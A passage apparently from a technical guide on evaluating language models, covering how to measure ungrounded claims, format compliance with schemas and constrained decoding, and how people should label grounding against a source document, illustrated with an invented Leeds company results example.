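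The danger is that this step also removes inventions. A tester might class "management expects continued growth" as a forecast and drop it because nobody can verify the future. Answer A would then have one ungrounded claim out of four, and its rate would fall to 25%. But the statement is about what management expects, and a reader can easily check whether the source reports any such expectation. Forecasts and opinions that the answer attributes to someone should therefore stay in. The line will not always be this clear, and even annotators with scientific training struggled to agree on which claims need checking in a pilot by Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*

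The tester also needs a rule for ambiguous sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson's method discards a whole sentence if the context doesn't settle its meaning, even when part of the sentence is clear. This is sensible for a fact-checking service, which shouldn't guess. In a test, however, it lets a model lower its ungrounded-claim rate by writing vaguely, so the tester should report how many sentences or claims this step removed.

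Answer B's remark "The excerpt gives no revenue figure" raises a different question, which is whether to count responses that decline to answer. Min and colleagues leave out biographies that a model declines to write. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), which scores answers to biomedical questions, excludes replies like "I don't know" because they concern how informative the model is, not whether it is truthful.

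A similar rule works for the Leeds example. A statement that the source lacks something does not count towards $C$ or $S$. The tester checks it separately and records it as a correct or incorrect abstention. Under this rule, A's rate is 2/5, or 40%, and B's is 0/2, or 0%. Counting such statements as supported claims would leave B's rate at zero, but it would also let a model lower its rate by listing things the source doesn't mention.

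### Finding evidence and labelling the claims

If the source is only three sentences long, a checker can compare every claim with the whole source. For a long report or a collection of documents, the checker usually needs a search program to find the relevant passages for each claim. If the program misses the right passage, a grounded claim may be counted as ungrounded, which raises the measured rate.

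When the evidence comes from the open web, "unsupported" mostly means "not found". Song, Kim and Iyyer had three annotators compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. A tester with a fixed source can do better by checking every unsupported claim a second time against the full document and counting it as ungrounded only if the support isn't there either.

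The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of splitter. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the same paragraphs with VeriScore, which searched the web for evidence, and with a version of FActScore that searched scientific survey papers. Both used the same program to extract claims, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.22. The researchers think the different evidence is the most likely reason, although the formulas also differ.

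The label can have two values (supported or unsupported) or more. VeriScore requires evidence for every part of a claim and merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one label. Merging them doesn't affect the rate, but separate labels help a developer tell intrinsic hallucinations from extrinsic ones.

Extra labels can change the rate if nobody states how to count them. FActScore has a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that don't belong in the biography or that depend on an earlier unsupported fact. FActScore counts these as failures in ChatGPT's score of 58.3%. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 64.5%. People and models will also make labelling mistakes, which shift the rate.

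### Adding coverage with F1@K

Like the grounding criterion for whole answers, the ungrounded-claim rate doesn't count omissions, so an answer of one safe sentence would get a perfect zero. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of abstentions and the number of facts per answer alongside the score. In their study, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

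VeriScore combines both sides in *F1@K*, a version of the F1 score that it takes from an earlier method. Here, precision $P$ is the supported share of the claims, and recall $R$ compares the number of supported claims with a target $K$:

$$P = \frac{S}{C} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

The score is $2PR/(P+R)$ as before, or zero if $S$ is zero. With a target of three, A has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.75. B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives 0.80. Other targets give different results:

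| | $C$ | $S$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

B scores higher with a target of three, the two answers tie at four, and A scores higher at five. The rule for B's remark affects the result just as much. If the remark counted as a supported claim, B would have $C = S = 3$ and score higher at every target in the table, with 0.75 to A's 0.60 at $K=5$.

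Song, Kim and Iyyer set $K$ to the median number of claims made by all the tested models in each type of task. It ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for a set of questions that need long answers. The target depends on which models are compared, and it counts their unsupported claims. If most of them fill in all five fields of the Leeds template, $K$ becomes 5, and B loses points for making fewer claims, even though the others invented some of theirs. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims instead, so invented claims don't raise $K$, but its scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

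F1@K is also surprisingly lenient towards guessing. As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{C+K}$$

Suppose a model that hasn't yet reached the target considers adding one more claim, which has probability $p$ of being supported. The claim adds 1 to $C$ for certain and 1 to $S$ with probability $p$. It raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(S+p)}{C+1+K} > \frac{2S}{C+K}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{S}{C+K}$$

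The right-hand side is half the current score. At $K=5$, B has a score of 0.57, so any guess with more than a 29% chance of being right is worth making. That is far below the 90% threshold that might suit a financial summary. A developer who selects or trains models by F1@K therefore encourages invented claims that the plain ungrounded-claim rate would penalise.

The measure favours longer answers for the same reason. On VeriScore's 0–100 scale, a newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an older one 56.0. Song, Kim and Iyyer attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter answers, which were about 9 sentences long instead of 16.

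For a test with documents, the most defensible $K$ is the number of wanted facts that the source contains, counted separately for each input. The Leeds source contains three (growth, the plant and the dividend), so B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.75. But reporting the ungrounded-claim rate and coverage separately is more informative. A covers all three facts but 40% of its claims are ungrounded, while B covers two facts and has no ungrounded claims.

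Measuring coverage requires splitting the source into parts, as well as the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models judge answers to ambiguous questions. Half of the answers gave only the first half of the reference answer. Three models that split the answer into claims and checked each one recognised 12.5% to 55.5% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. When the same models split the reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part, they recognised 74.5% to 95%.

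The instruction for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness, which probably widened the gap. Still, omissions don't appear in a list of what the answer contains. On a different dataset, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole.

### Entities, claims, sentences or whole answers

Hallucination can also be measured in units smaller than a claim. In *Hallu Entity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled names, dates and other short phrases, which they call entities. In the statement that Lanny Flaherty is "an American actor born on December 18, 1949", they mark the date as hallucinated and "American" as correct. Labelling entities shows which part of a statement is wrong and which kinds of words are hallucinated more often. In their data, 36% of numbers were hallucinated, compared with 12% of prepositions.

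The overall hallucination rate looks much lower when counted by entity than by claim. Yeh and colleagues found that 15% of entities were hallucinated in ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. FActScore's annotators had marked about 32% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies as unsupported and another 10% as irrelevant. Each biography contains about 120 entities, so nearly every word belongs to one, and many entities, like the name in the prompt, are almost impossible to get wrong. Differences in averaging may also explain some of the gap.

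Sentences are easier to count and need no splitting, but a sentence with one error among four facts is marked as wrong, just like one that is wrong throughout. Counting entities also misses errors in how facts are connected, such as a false "because". Claims are the best general unit for documents because a reader could believe and act on each one. Whole answers also matter when the tester averages the results.

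### Three averages

Suppose a model gives two answers. One has 20 claims, of which one is ungrounded, and the other has two claims, of which one is ungrounded. There are three common ways to summarise them:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all claims | 2 / 22 | 9.1% |
| Average of each answer's rate | (5% + 50%) / 2 | 27.5% |
| Share of answers with an ungrounded claim | 2 / 2 | 100% |

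All three ways of computing the rate are correct. Pooling all claims gives long answers more influence, so a model can lower its rate by writing at length on the subjects it handles well. FActScore and DAHL average by answer, which gives every input the same weight but lets a very short answer move the result a lot. Comparing two models makes no sense if one rate is pooled and the other is averaged by answer.

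The share of affected answers is closest to what a user experiences, and it is usually much higher than the rate for claims. If 3% of claims are ungrounded and each answer has 20 independent claims, the share of answers with at least one ungrounded claim is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

So if errors were independent, a model with an apparently low rate of 3% would produce a flawed summary almost half the time. But one wrong fact often leads to others, and Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers are affected. In the extreme case, 3% of the answers would be entirely invented and the rest would be perfect. The tester should therefore count the affected answers directly rather than estimate their number from the claim rate.

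### Weighting by severity

All these measures treat a wrong revenue figure and a wrong job title as equal. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much this matters. They had a model write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions and then change or remove the single most important piece of information in each. In one altered answer, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache. These are the averages for questions with one right answer:

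| Measure | Original | Key fact changed | Key fact removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Supported share of vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer to the question was wrong, because the other 20 or so claims were unaffected. When a model labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important, and only the vital ones were counted, the score fell by 24 points. But 45% of the unaltered answers also had an unsupported vital claim, so this measure can't identify the altered answers on its own. It also helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where many claims seem important and it isn't obvious which matter most. None of the three detects a missing fact.

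Wanner and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a claim by how many of several strong models include it in their own answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the facts an answer should contain by relevance and salience. Both measure importance, which isn't the same as the harm an error would do. A revenue figure that appears in only one document and in no other model's answer could still be the one number a reader acts on.

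A template makes it easier to weight errors, because the tester can set a weight for each field before seeing any answers. Suppose an error in revenue, growth or outlook has a weight of 3 and an error in sites or dividend has a weight of 1. Answer A's weighted rate is then 6/11, or 55%, compared with an unweighted rate of 40%. The weight of 3 is a judgement about consequences, so the tester should report both rates.

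Padding an output with correct claims can still improve its weighted rate. If A gained ten correct lines with a weight of 1 each, its rate would fall to 6/21, or 29%, although it would still contain the invented revenue and outlook. The total weight of its ungrounded claims would stay at 6.

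## Measuring format compliance

The ungrounded-claim rate doesn't measure form. Answer B has a rate of zero, but a program that expects the template's five fields couldn't use the answer. *Format compliance* is the share of answers that meet layout or structure rules a program can check, and it varies a lot depending on the rules the tester chooses.

### Five measures

Suppose the company wants its summaries in JSON, a plain-text notation in which each field has a name and a value. A *schema* is a list of the fields, with the type of value each may hold and whether an answer must include it. From weakest to strictest, the usual measures are roughly these:

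| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Parse rate | Answers that a program can read as JSON at all |
| Schema rate | Answers with the right fields and types of value |
| Fields completed | Fields in the template that hold a value |
| Rules met | Individual rules that the answers follow |
| All rules met | Answers that follow every rule |

Successful parsing is a weak test of format compliance. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which used a model to extract a dataset from research articles, reports outputs that parsed but left out some of the requested fields or added new ones.

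Output can fit a schema perfectly and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the answer key, and fewer than half of its answers were right in every field. No model matched the key on more than 83.0% of values. Some mismatches are harmless, like "United States" where the key has "American", but others are real errors, such as a target market of "25 to 35" when the meeting transcript gave 15 to 35.

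The last two measures can also differ widely. If a template has five rules and a model follows each one 95% of the time, the share of answers that follow all five is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

if the failures are independent. It could be as high as 95% if the same answers break every rule, or as low as 75% if no answer breaks more than one. For 95% of answers to be fully compliant with independent failures, the model has to follow each rule about 99% of the time.

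### Strict and loose scoring

Many tests, like IFEval, use a simple program to check whether a response follows rules. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more rules drawn from 25 types, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase.

Under *strict* scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This can be too harsh. If the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make the comparison fail. *Loose* scoring checks eight versions of the answer and accepts it if any version passes. One is the original, and the others come from removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. GPT-4 followed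 all the rules in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. It followed 83.6% of the individual rules under strict scoring.

Loose scoring also passes some answers that don't follow the instructions. For example, an answer that exceeds its word limit may pass once the scoring program removes a line. Strict scoring is better if software will read the answers, since a stray "Sure, here it is" can break a program. If people will read them, the loose score is more useful.

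*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still uses IFEval, with both kinds of scoring, and gives zero to any answer in the wrong language. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 types of rule, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). That paper also uses FollowBench, where a language model judges rules that code can't check, such as style. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that models overfit the existing tests, so a tester should write rules for the template in use rather than rely on a published score.

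### Training on facts can damage format

Developers might expect fine-tuning to improve format even if it does nothing for grounding. That depends on the examples. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about either biomedical research or energy and engineering. They then tested the models on IFEval prompts with strict scoring. The last column is for their own method:

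| Type of rule | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | InstructReplay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 59.4% | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Sections, lists, JSON | 89.8% | 35.2% | 90.7% |
| Placeholders, postscripts | 100.0% | 23.6% | 94.4% |
| Set opening or closing phrase | 89.7% | 12.8% | 88.5% |

Compliance fell by 11 points on length rules but by 55 to 77 points on rules about structure and specific content. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models learned to be brief on other prompts too. Their median response to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which also broke the lower-case rule.

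InstructReplay mixes the starting model's own answers to general instructions into the training data. This prevented most of the damage, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without it. The figures for individual rule types are rough because some types had only about a dozen test rules per model, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance.

A model fine-tuned on template examples would probably keep following the template, since every example repeats it. But it could lose formatting abilities that the examples don't use, so the test should include a few formatting rules that aren't in the template.

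### Constrained decoding

Developers can also enforce a format while the model is writing. In *constrained decoding*, a program steps in before each token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The program works out which tokens the schema allows at that point.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token from them.

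Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}$$

where $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is everything before it, $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens and $Z_t$ is their total probability before scaling. (The prompt is left out here for brevity.)

A finished answer then has to fit the schema. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* lists two exceptions: the model may refuse for safety reasons, or the answer may be cut off at its length limit. The guide distinguishes Structured Outputs from the older "JSON mode", which ensures only that the output parses as JSON.

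None of the four steps involves the source. If the schema requires a number for revenue, 3.3 and 2.1 are equally valid. Enforcement can even make an invention certain. Suppose the fine-tuned model has read the Leeds results and is about to fill in the revenue field. These probabilities are made up:

| Next token | Model alone | Number required | Number or null allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| null (JSON's empty value) | 70% | 0% | 87.5% |
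| Quotation mark, to begin "not stated" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| A digit | 10% | 100% | 12.5% |

The model had a 90% chance of abstaining, but the schema blocked both ways of doing so.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't make the right answer less likely, provided the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Constrained decoding divides the probability of the right answer by the product of the $Z_t$ values, each of which is at most 1. But the proof applies only if the schema allows the right answer. For the Leeds revenue field, the right answer is null, and a schema that requires a number excludes it.

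### Letting a field be empty

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested this with customer-support tickets whose transcripts were missing. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it replied in free text or when the schema included a value for missing information. When the schema required a real value in every field, it invented content in all 20 trials. With only 20 trials per condition, the true rate in the first two conditions could be as high as about 14%, but that is still far below the rate in the third.

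Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet refused in ordinary prose all 20 times when given the same required fields. Claude Opus returned JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". These replies broke the schema, so a format score would rank them all below GPT-5.5's inventions, and strict enforcement would have blocked them. Sonnet's refusals did not carry over to other templates. It made up the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials with social-media threads, so each template needs its own test.

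An instruction not to invent anything was not enough to fix this for most of the models. The schema itself has to make abstaining valid:

```
"revenue":  {"type": ["number", "null"]}
"dividend": {"enum": ["declared", "none proposed", "not stated"]}
```

The first line allows either a number or null. The second gives a closed list of values, which removes the ambiguity of "Dividend: none". The schema should still require both fields to be present. If the model can leave a field out, the tester can't tell whether it found no value or failed to look for one. *HUGO-CS* describes this problem. *PhantomFill* suggests an automatic check that flags every required field whose closed list has no value for missing information.

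Filler values are a poor substitute because readers can mistake them for real ones. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, tells models to put "#" in a required text field they can't fill, which a reader can at least recognise as a filler. For a closed list, it tells them to use the first permitted value if the schema sets no default. If "declared" were the first permitted value in the dividend field, a reader couldn't tell it was a filler.

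When a field can correctly be empty, the share of fields completed is a bad measure, because it rewards invented values and penalises correct nulls. Two unrelated tests, both called ExtractBench, score fields against the source instead. The *ExtractBench* of February 2026 counts a value as a hallucination if the source has none, and a missing value as an omission if the source has one. The *ExtractBench* of July 2026 gives credit for a correct null and lowers both precision and recall for an invented value. Scored against the source, Answer A gets three fields out of five right. An answer with the same three facts and two nulls would get all five right, although it fills in only 60% of them.

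### Whether a required format harms reasoning

A strict format might also make the content worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two similar notations. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B answered 75% correctly in free text but 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. The order of the fields caused some of the errors. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer before the reasoning in JSON mode, so the reasoning couldn't help. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

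Kurt, in *Say What You Mean* (2024), replied that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the structured answers scored 1 to 4 points higher. Kurt's company makes software for structured generation, and the largest gain was about six questions out of 150, so the result is better evidence against a large loss than for a benefit. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) accepts the rebuttal for Llama 3 8B but not as a general rule.

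Later work separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy hardly moved:

| Condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Free text | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% |

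Most of the loss therefore came from the request for a format. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for one. But when a program enforced XML output, one of them lost 59 points in maths. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which were valid XML but useless as answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompts were the same. However, their scoring favours enforcement because it counts a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before scoring them. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' schemas also included a hint, for example that the answer had exactly four letters.

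*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B but by 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, while requesting it without enforcement changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which enforcement lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that the harm is greatest for very small models, because they need room to write out intermediate steps.

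The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task. It is probably small for a template that mostly copies facts from a document. In Singh and colleagues' test on meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The risk is greater if the model has to calculate a field, such as growth from two years of sales. A miscalculated figure is an ungrounded claim. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely first and then convert its answer to the required format, which roughly doubles the number of tokens. Testers considering enforcement should run the same inputs with and without it.

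### Reporting format and grounding together

A test report should cross format with grounding and not give only a separate score for each. Here is an invented result for 200 answers, where "valid" means that an answer follows every format rule:

| | No ungrounded claims | At least one ungrounded claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid format | 110 | 50 |
| Invalid format | 30 | 10 |

Of these answers, 80% have a valid format and 70% have no ungrounded claims, but only 55% meet both conditions. From the first two rates alone, the share that meets both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

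Answer A belongs in the top right cell and Answer B in the bottom left. The top right needs the most attention because its answers pass every format check. Answers in the bottom left can often be repaired, because a program or a second request can put their grounded content into the right fields.

Some benchmarks don't capture this difference. Singh and colleagues give an answer no credit for its values if it breaks the schema, so Answer B would score the same as an invalid answer full of invented values. This scoring makes sense if the software discards invalid answers, but it doesn't show how much of the content was usable.

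The table needs a coverage figure beside it because, if the schema allows empty fields, a model could return null for every field and all 200 of its answers would fall in the top left cell.

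## Labelling grounding by hand

A program can check whether an answer follows a template, but someone has to read the source to decide whether it supports a claim. A tester who leaves most of this reading to a model still needs people to label a sample to find out how often the model is wrong. People don't always agree on these labels, and the rules they follow can affect the results as much as how carefully they read. In one dataset, either about 6% or about 22% of GPT-5's sentences count as ungrounded, depending on the rule on outside knowledge.

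### What to label

Claims are the best unit to label, as they are for calculating the rate, though many projects use sentences. Labelling whole answers is quicker, but it hides disagreement, because two people can reject the same answer for different reasons. For *RAGTruth* (2024), an early collection of labelled answers based on documents, two people labelled each answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers but only 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that the labels people give to whole summaries don't reliably match the individual sentences. It is safer to label claims or sentences and work out the label for the whole answer from those.

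Labellers who mark stretches of text need a rule for how much to mark. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), labellers were asked to mark the smallest stretch that would have to change to make the answer grounded. In the Leeds example, that would be "£3.3 billion" and not the whole revenue line.

### How much outside knowledge to allow

The guidelines should first state whether the labels record grounding or truth, since Valjakka and colleagues point out that the same yes/no label can stand for either. They also need to state how much outside knowledge a labeller may use. Some is unavoidable, because nobody can read a document without knowing things it doesn't explain.

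For example, a golf article reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, so to them the article seems to support the summary, but someone who doesn't follow golf won't find six Masters wins in the article.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, built a dataset called VeriGray to deal with such cases. It contains 412 summaries by several models, with 2,044 sentences in total. The labellers put each sentence through a decision tree, which works roughly like this:

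1. If the sentence states no fact, such as "Would you like to learn more?", it gets the label "no fact".
2. If the source supports the sentence, the label is "explicitly supported" or "implicitly supported", depending on whether the labeller had to infer anything.
3. If the source supports it only in combination with outside knowledge, the label is "out-dependent".
4. Otherwise, the label is "contradicting" if the sentence conflicts with the source and "fabricated" if it doesn't.

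If a sentence has more than one reading, the labeller goes through the tree once for each. If the results differ, the labeller marks the sentence "ambiguous".

The formal definitions extend the notation for the grounding criterion. $R$ is the source, $s$ is the sentence and $E$ is outside knowledge, which doesn't include knowledge of the language. $R \cup E$ is the source and outside knowledge together.

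| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly supported | $R \models s$, and $R$ has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in $s$ | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | $R \models s$, but without such an equivalent for every part | 13% |
| Out-dependent | $R \not\models s$, but $R \cup E \models s$ | 9% |
| Fabricated | $R \not\models s$, $R \not\models \neg s$ and $R \cup E \not\models s$ | 12% |
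| Contradicting | $R \models \neg s$ | about 3% |

The remaining 2% or so are ambiguous or state no fact. Labellers had to give a web address for every out-dependent sentence and evidence from the source for every contradicting or fabricated one.

An earlier dataset, *FaithBench* (2024), also had labels for doubtful cases, but it defined them by how readers would react. A hallucination was "benign" if readers would accept it because outside knowledge or common sense supports it, and a case was "questionable" if people might differ on it. Agreement on both labels was low. One summary credited the golfer Camilo Villegas with tying a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record in the article was for five holes-in-one by all the players that day. One of FaithBench's four labellers called this benign and two called it questionable, while its label in VeriGray is "fabricated".

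### How far the rule moves the rate

A tester who reports a single rate has to decide whether out-dependent sentences count as ungrounded. This makes a large difference in VeriGray:

| Model | Contradicting or fabricated | Out-dependent or ambiguous | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | at most 16% | at most 19% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | at most 16% | 32% to 48% |
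| All models | about 15% | about 10% | about 25% |

The upper limits are there because Ding and colleagues report that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of doubtful sentences, at 16%. These three models rank in the same order under either rule, but the gaps between them change a lot. Qwen's rate is more than five times GPT-5's under the lenient rule and at most about twice GPT-5's under the strict one.

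The percentages don't apply to other documents or to current models. The articles came from FaithBench, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithBench's creators chose articles on which automatic hallucination detectors often disagreed.

The out-dependent label also covers both things the source says and facts the model added. In the golf example, outside knowledge helps the reader understand something the source says. In another example, an article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the model's summary correctly adds that the shortlist is from 2014. The £3.3 billion in the Leeds example would also be out-dependent if a labeller found it in the company's accounts.

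*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) has a rule that separates these cases. Labellers could look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. One answer correctly called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article didn't give his job, so the label was "not mentioned". Under this rule, the green jacket would probably count as supported, but the Booker date and the £3.3 billion would not.

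That seems the best default for a test on documents. It still leaves some borderline cases, such as an answer that the company closed its "Yorkshire plant", which is supported only if the reader knows where Leeds is. The tester should decide each such case as it comes up and add the decision to the guidelines.

### Other rules to write down

Chen and colleagues' dataset, TRIVIA+, has four labels for sentences: supported, contradicted, not mentioned and supplementary. The last is for remarks that don't bear on the question. Their guidelines settle several other points that a tester could adopt:

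- A sentence that repeats an error in the source is supported.
- Paraphrases, sound inferences and simple arithmetic are allowed.
- Words like "today" refer to the date of the source. If a page from 1 August gives "today's" share price, an answer that gives it as the price on 8 August is contradicted.
- If two labels fit equally well, the stricter one applies.

Ding and colleagues add a rule for quotations. A summary may state as fact what a named source said, but it has to express some uncertainty if the source is anonymous.

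A template's fields also need labelling rules. The Leeds results state that the board proposed no dividend, but the company could have paid one earlier in the year. The tester should decide before labelling starts whether the results support "Dividend: none". The tester should also set a rule for rounding, such as whether 12.4% in the source supports 12% in the answer.

### Why careful people disagree

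Good rules don't remove all disagreement. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for mistakes in 14 public datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. They took 1,749 items and had four language models label each one. If a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three automated checks, two of the researchers examined the item themselves. There were 344 such items:

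| Researchers' verdict | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Human label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The two researchers agreed on only 52.4% of these items at first. They resolved some of the differences in a second round.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original datasets. They had already removed about 42% of the statements because a model found them too vague to check, and they didn't inspect items on which the models agreed with the human label. Both choices probably make the figure too low. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous items, a small model called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth in a ranking of nine models that check claims.

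Most of the ambiguous cases had one of these causes:

- **Incomplete or indirect sources (38%).** The source may give only a surname where the claim gives a full name.
- **Unclear wording (30%).** An example from VeriGray is a summary stating that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the label depends on what "in 2007" refers to.
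- **Unstated common knowledge (20%).** One item depended on whether the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.
- **Numbers (10%).** Labellers may disagree about whether 1,000 is an acceptable version of 1,000.3.

The 117 wrong labels are a different problem, because the researchers agreed on what those labels should have been. Seo and colleagues' counts before and after the corrections imply that most of them changed from unsupported to supported. A labeller who misses the relevant passage is likely to wrongly choose "unsupported".

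Evidence is easier to miss in a long source. In TRIVIA+, the average source has 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000. After two rounds of training, individual labellers were right only about 77% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the long sources. Ding and colleagues' software highlighted passages likely to be relevant to each sentence. Highlighting saves time, but Chen and colleagues told their labellers not to rely only on highlighted text, because the evidence might be elsewhere.

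People also disagree about which claims need checking at all. Abu Ahmad and colleagues recruited two people for each of five fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the field, to label 958 claims from paragraphs that two models had written about scientific concepts. The labellers first decided whether each claim was worth checking scientifically, and agreed 77% of the time. If they thought it was, they compared it with a survey paper and extracts from web pages to decide whether it was factual, and agreed 72% of the time. In a test of a fine-tuned model, one person should settle the list of claims before anyone labels them, so that all labellers calculate their rates from the same claims.

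### Training and double labelling

A pilot round shows where the guidelines are unclear. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, 17 people labelled 50 answers for each task. The researchers looked for common mistakes, rewrote the guidelines and had three people label the whole dataset again. Ding and colleagues' labellers had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. They also had to enter the intermediate steps of the decision tree, and the software rejected any label that didn't fit those steps.

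At least two people should then label each item without seeing each other's labels. They also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, so the tester should mix answers from the fine-tuned model and the starting model. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per item. At that speed, labelling 1,000 claims twice would take about 133 hours and cost about $3,300 at the $25 an hour that *RAGTruth*'s labellers received. The items Seo and colleagues used were unusually hard, so most claims should take less time.

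Chen and colleagues saved some of this effort by adding labellers only where they were needed. Each item first went to two of their 18 labellers. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two were added.

This method can't correct mistakes that the first two people share. When two of Chen and colleagues' labellers agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so about one in nine agreed labels was wrong. If two people are each right 77% of the time, choose between two labels and make independent mistakes, their agreed labels should be right

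$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 92\%$$

of the time. With four labels to choose from, the figure should be higher still, because two people who are both wrong would often choose different labels. The lower figure of 89% suggests that the same items mislead different people.

### Removing weak labellers

For the second round, Chen and colleagues removed several weak labellers, whom they identified with the *Dawid–Skene model*. This statistical method estimates how reliable each person is without an answer key:

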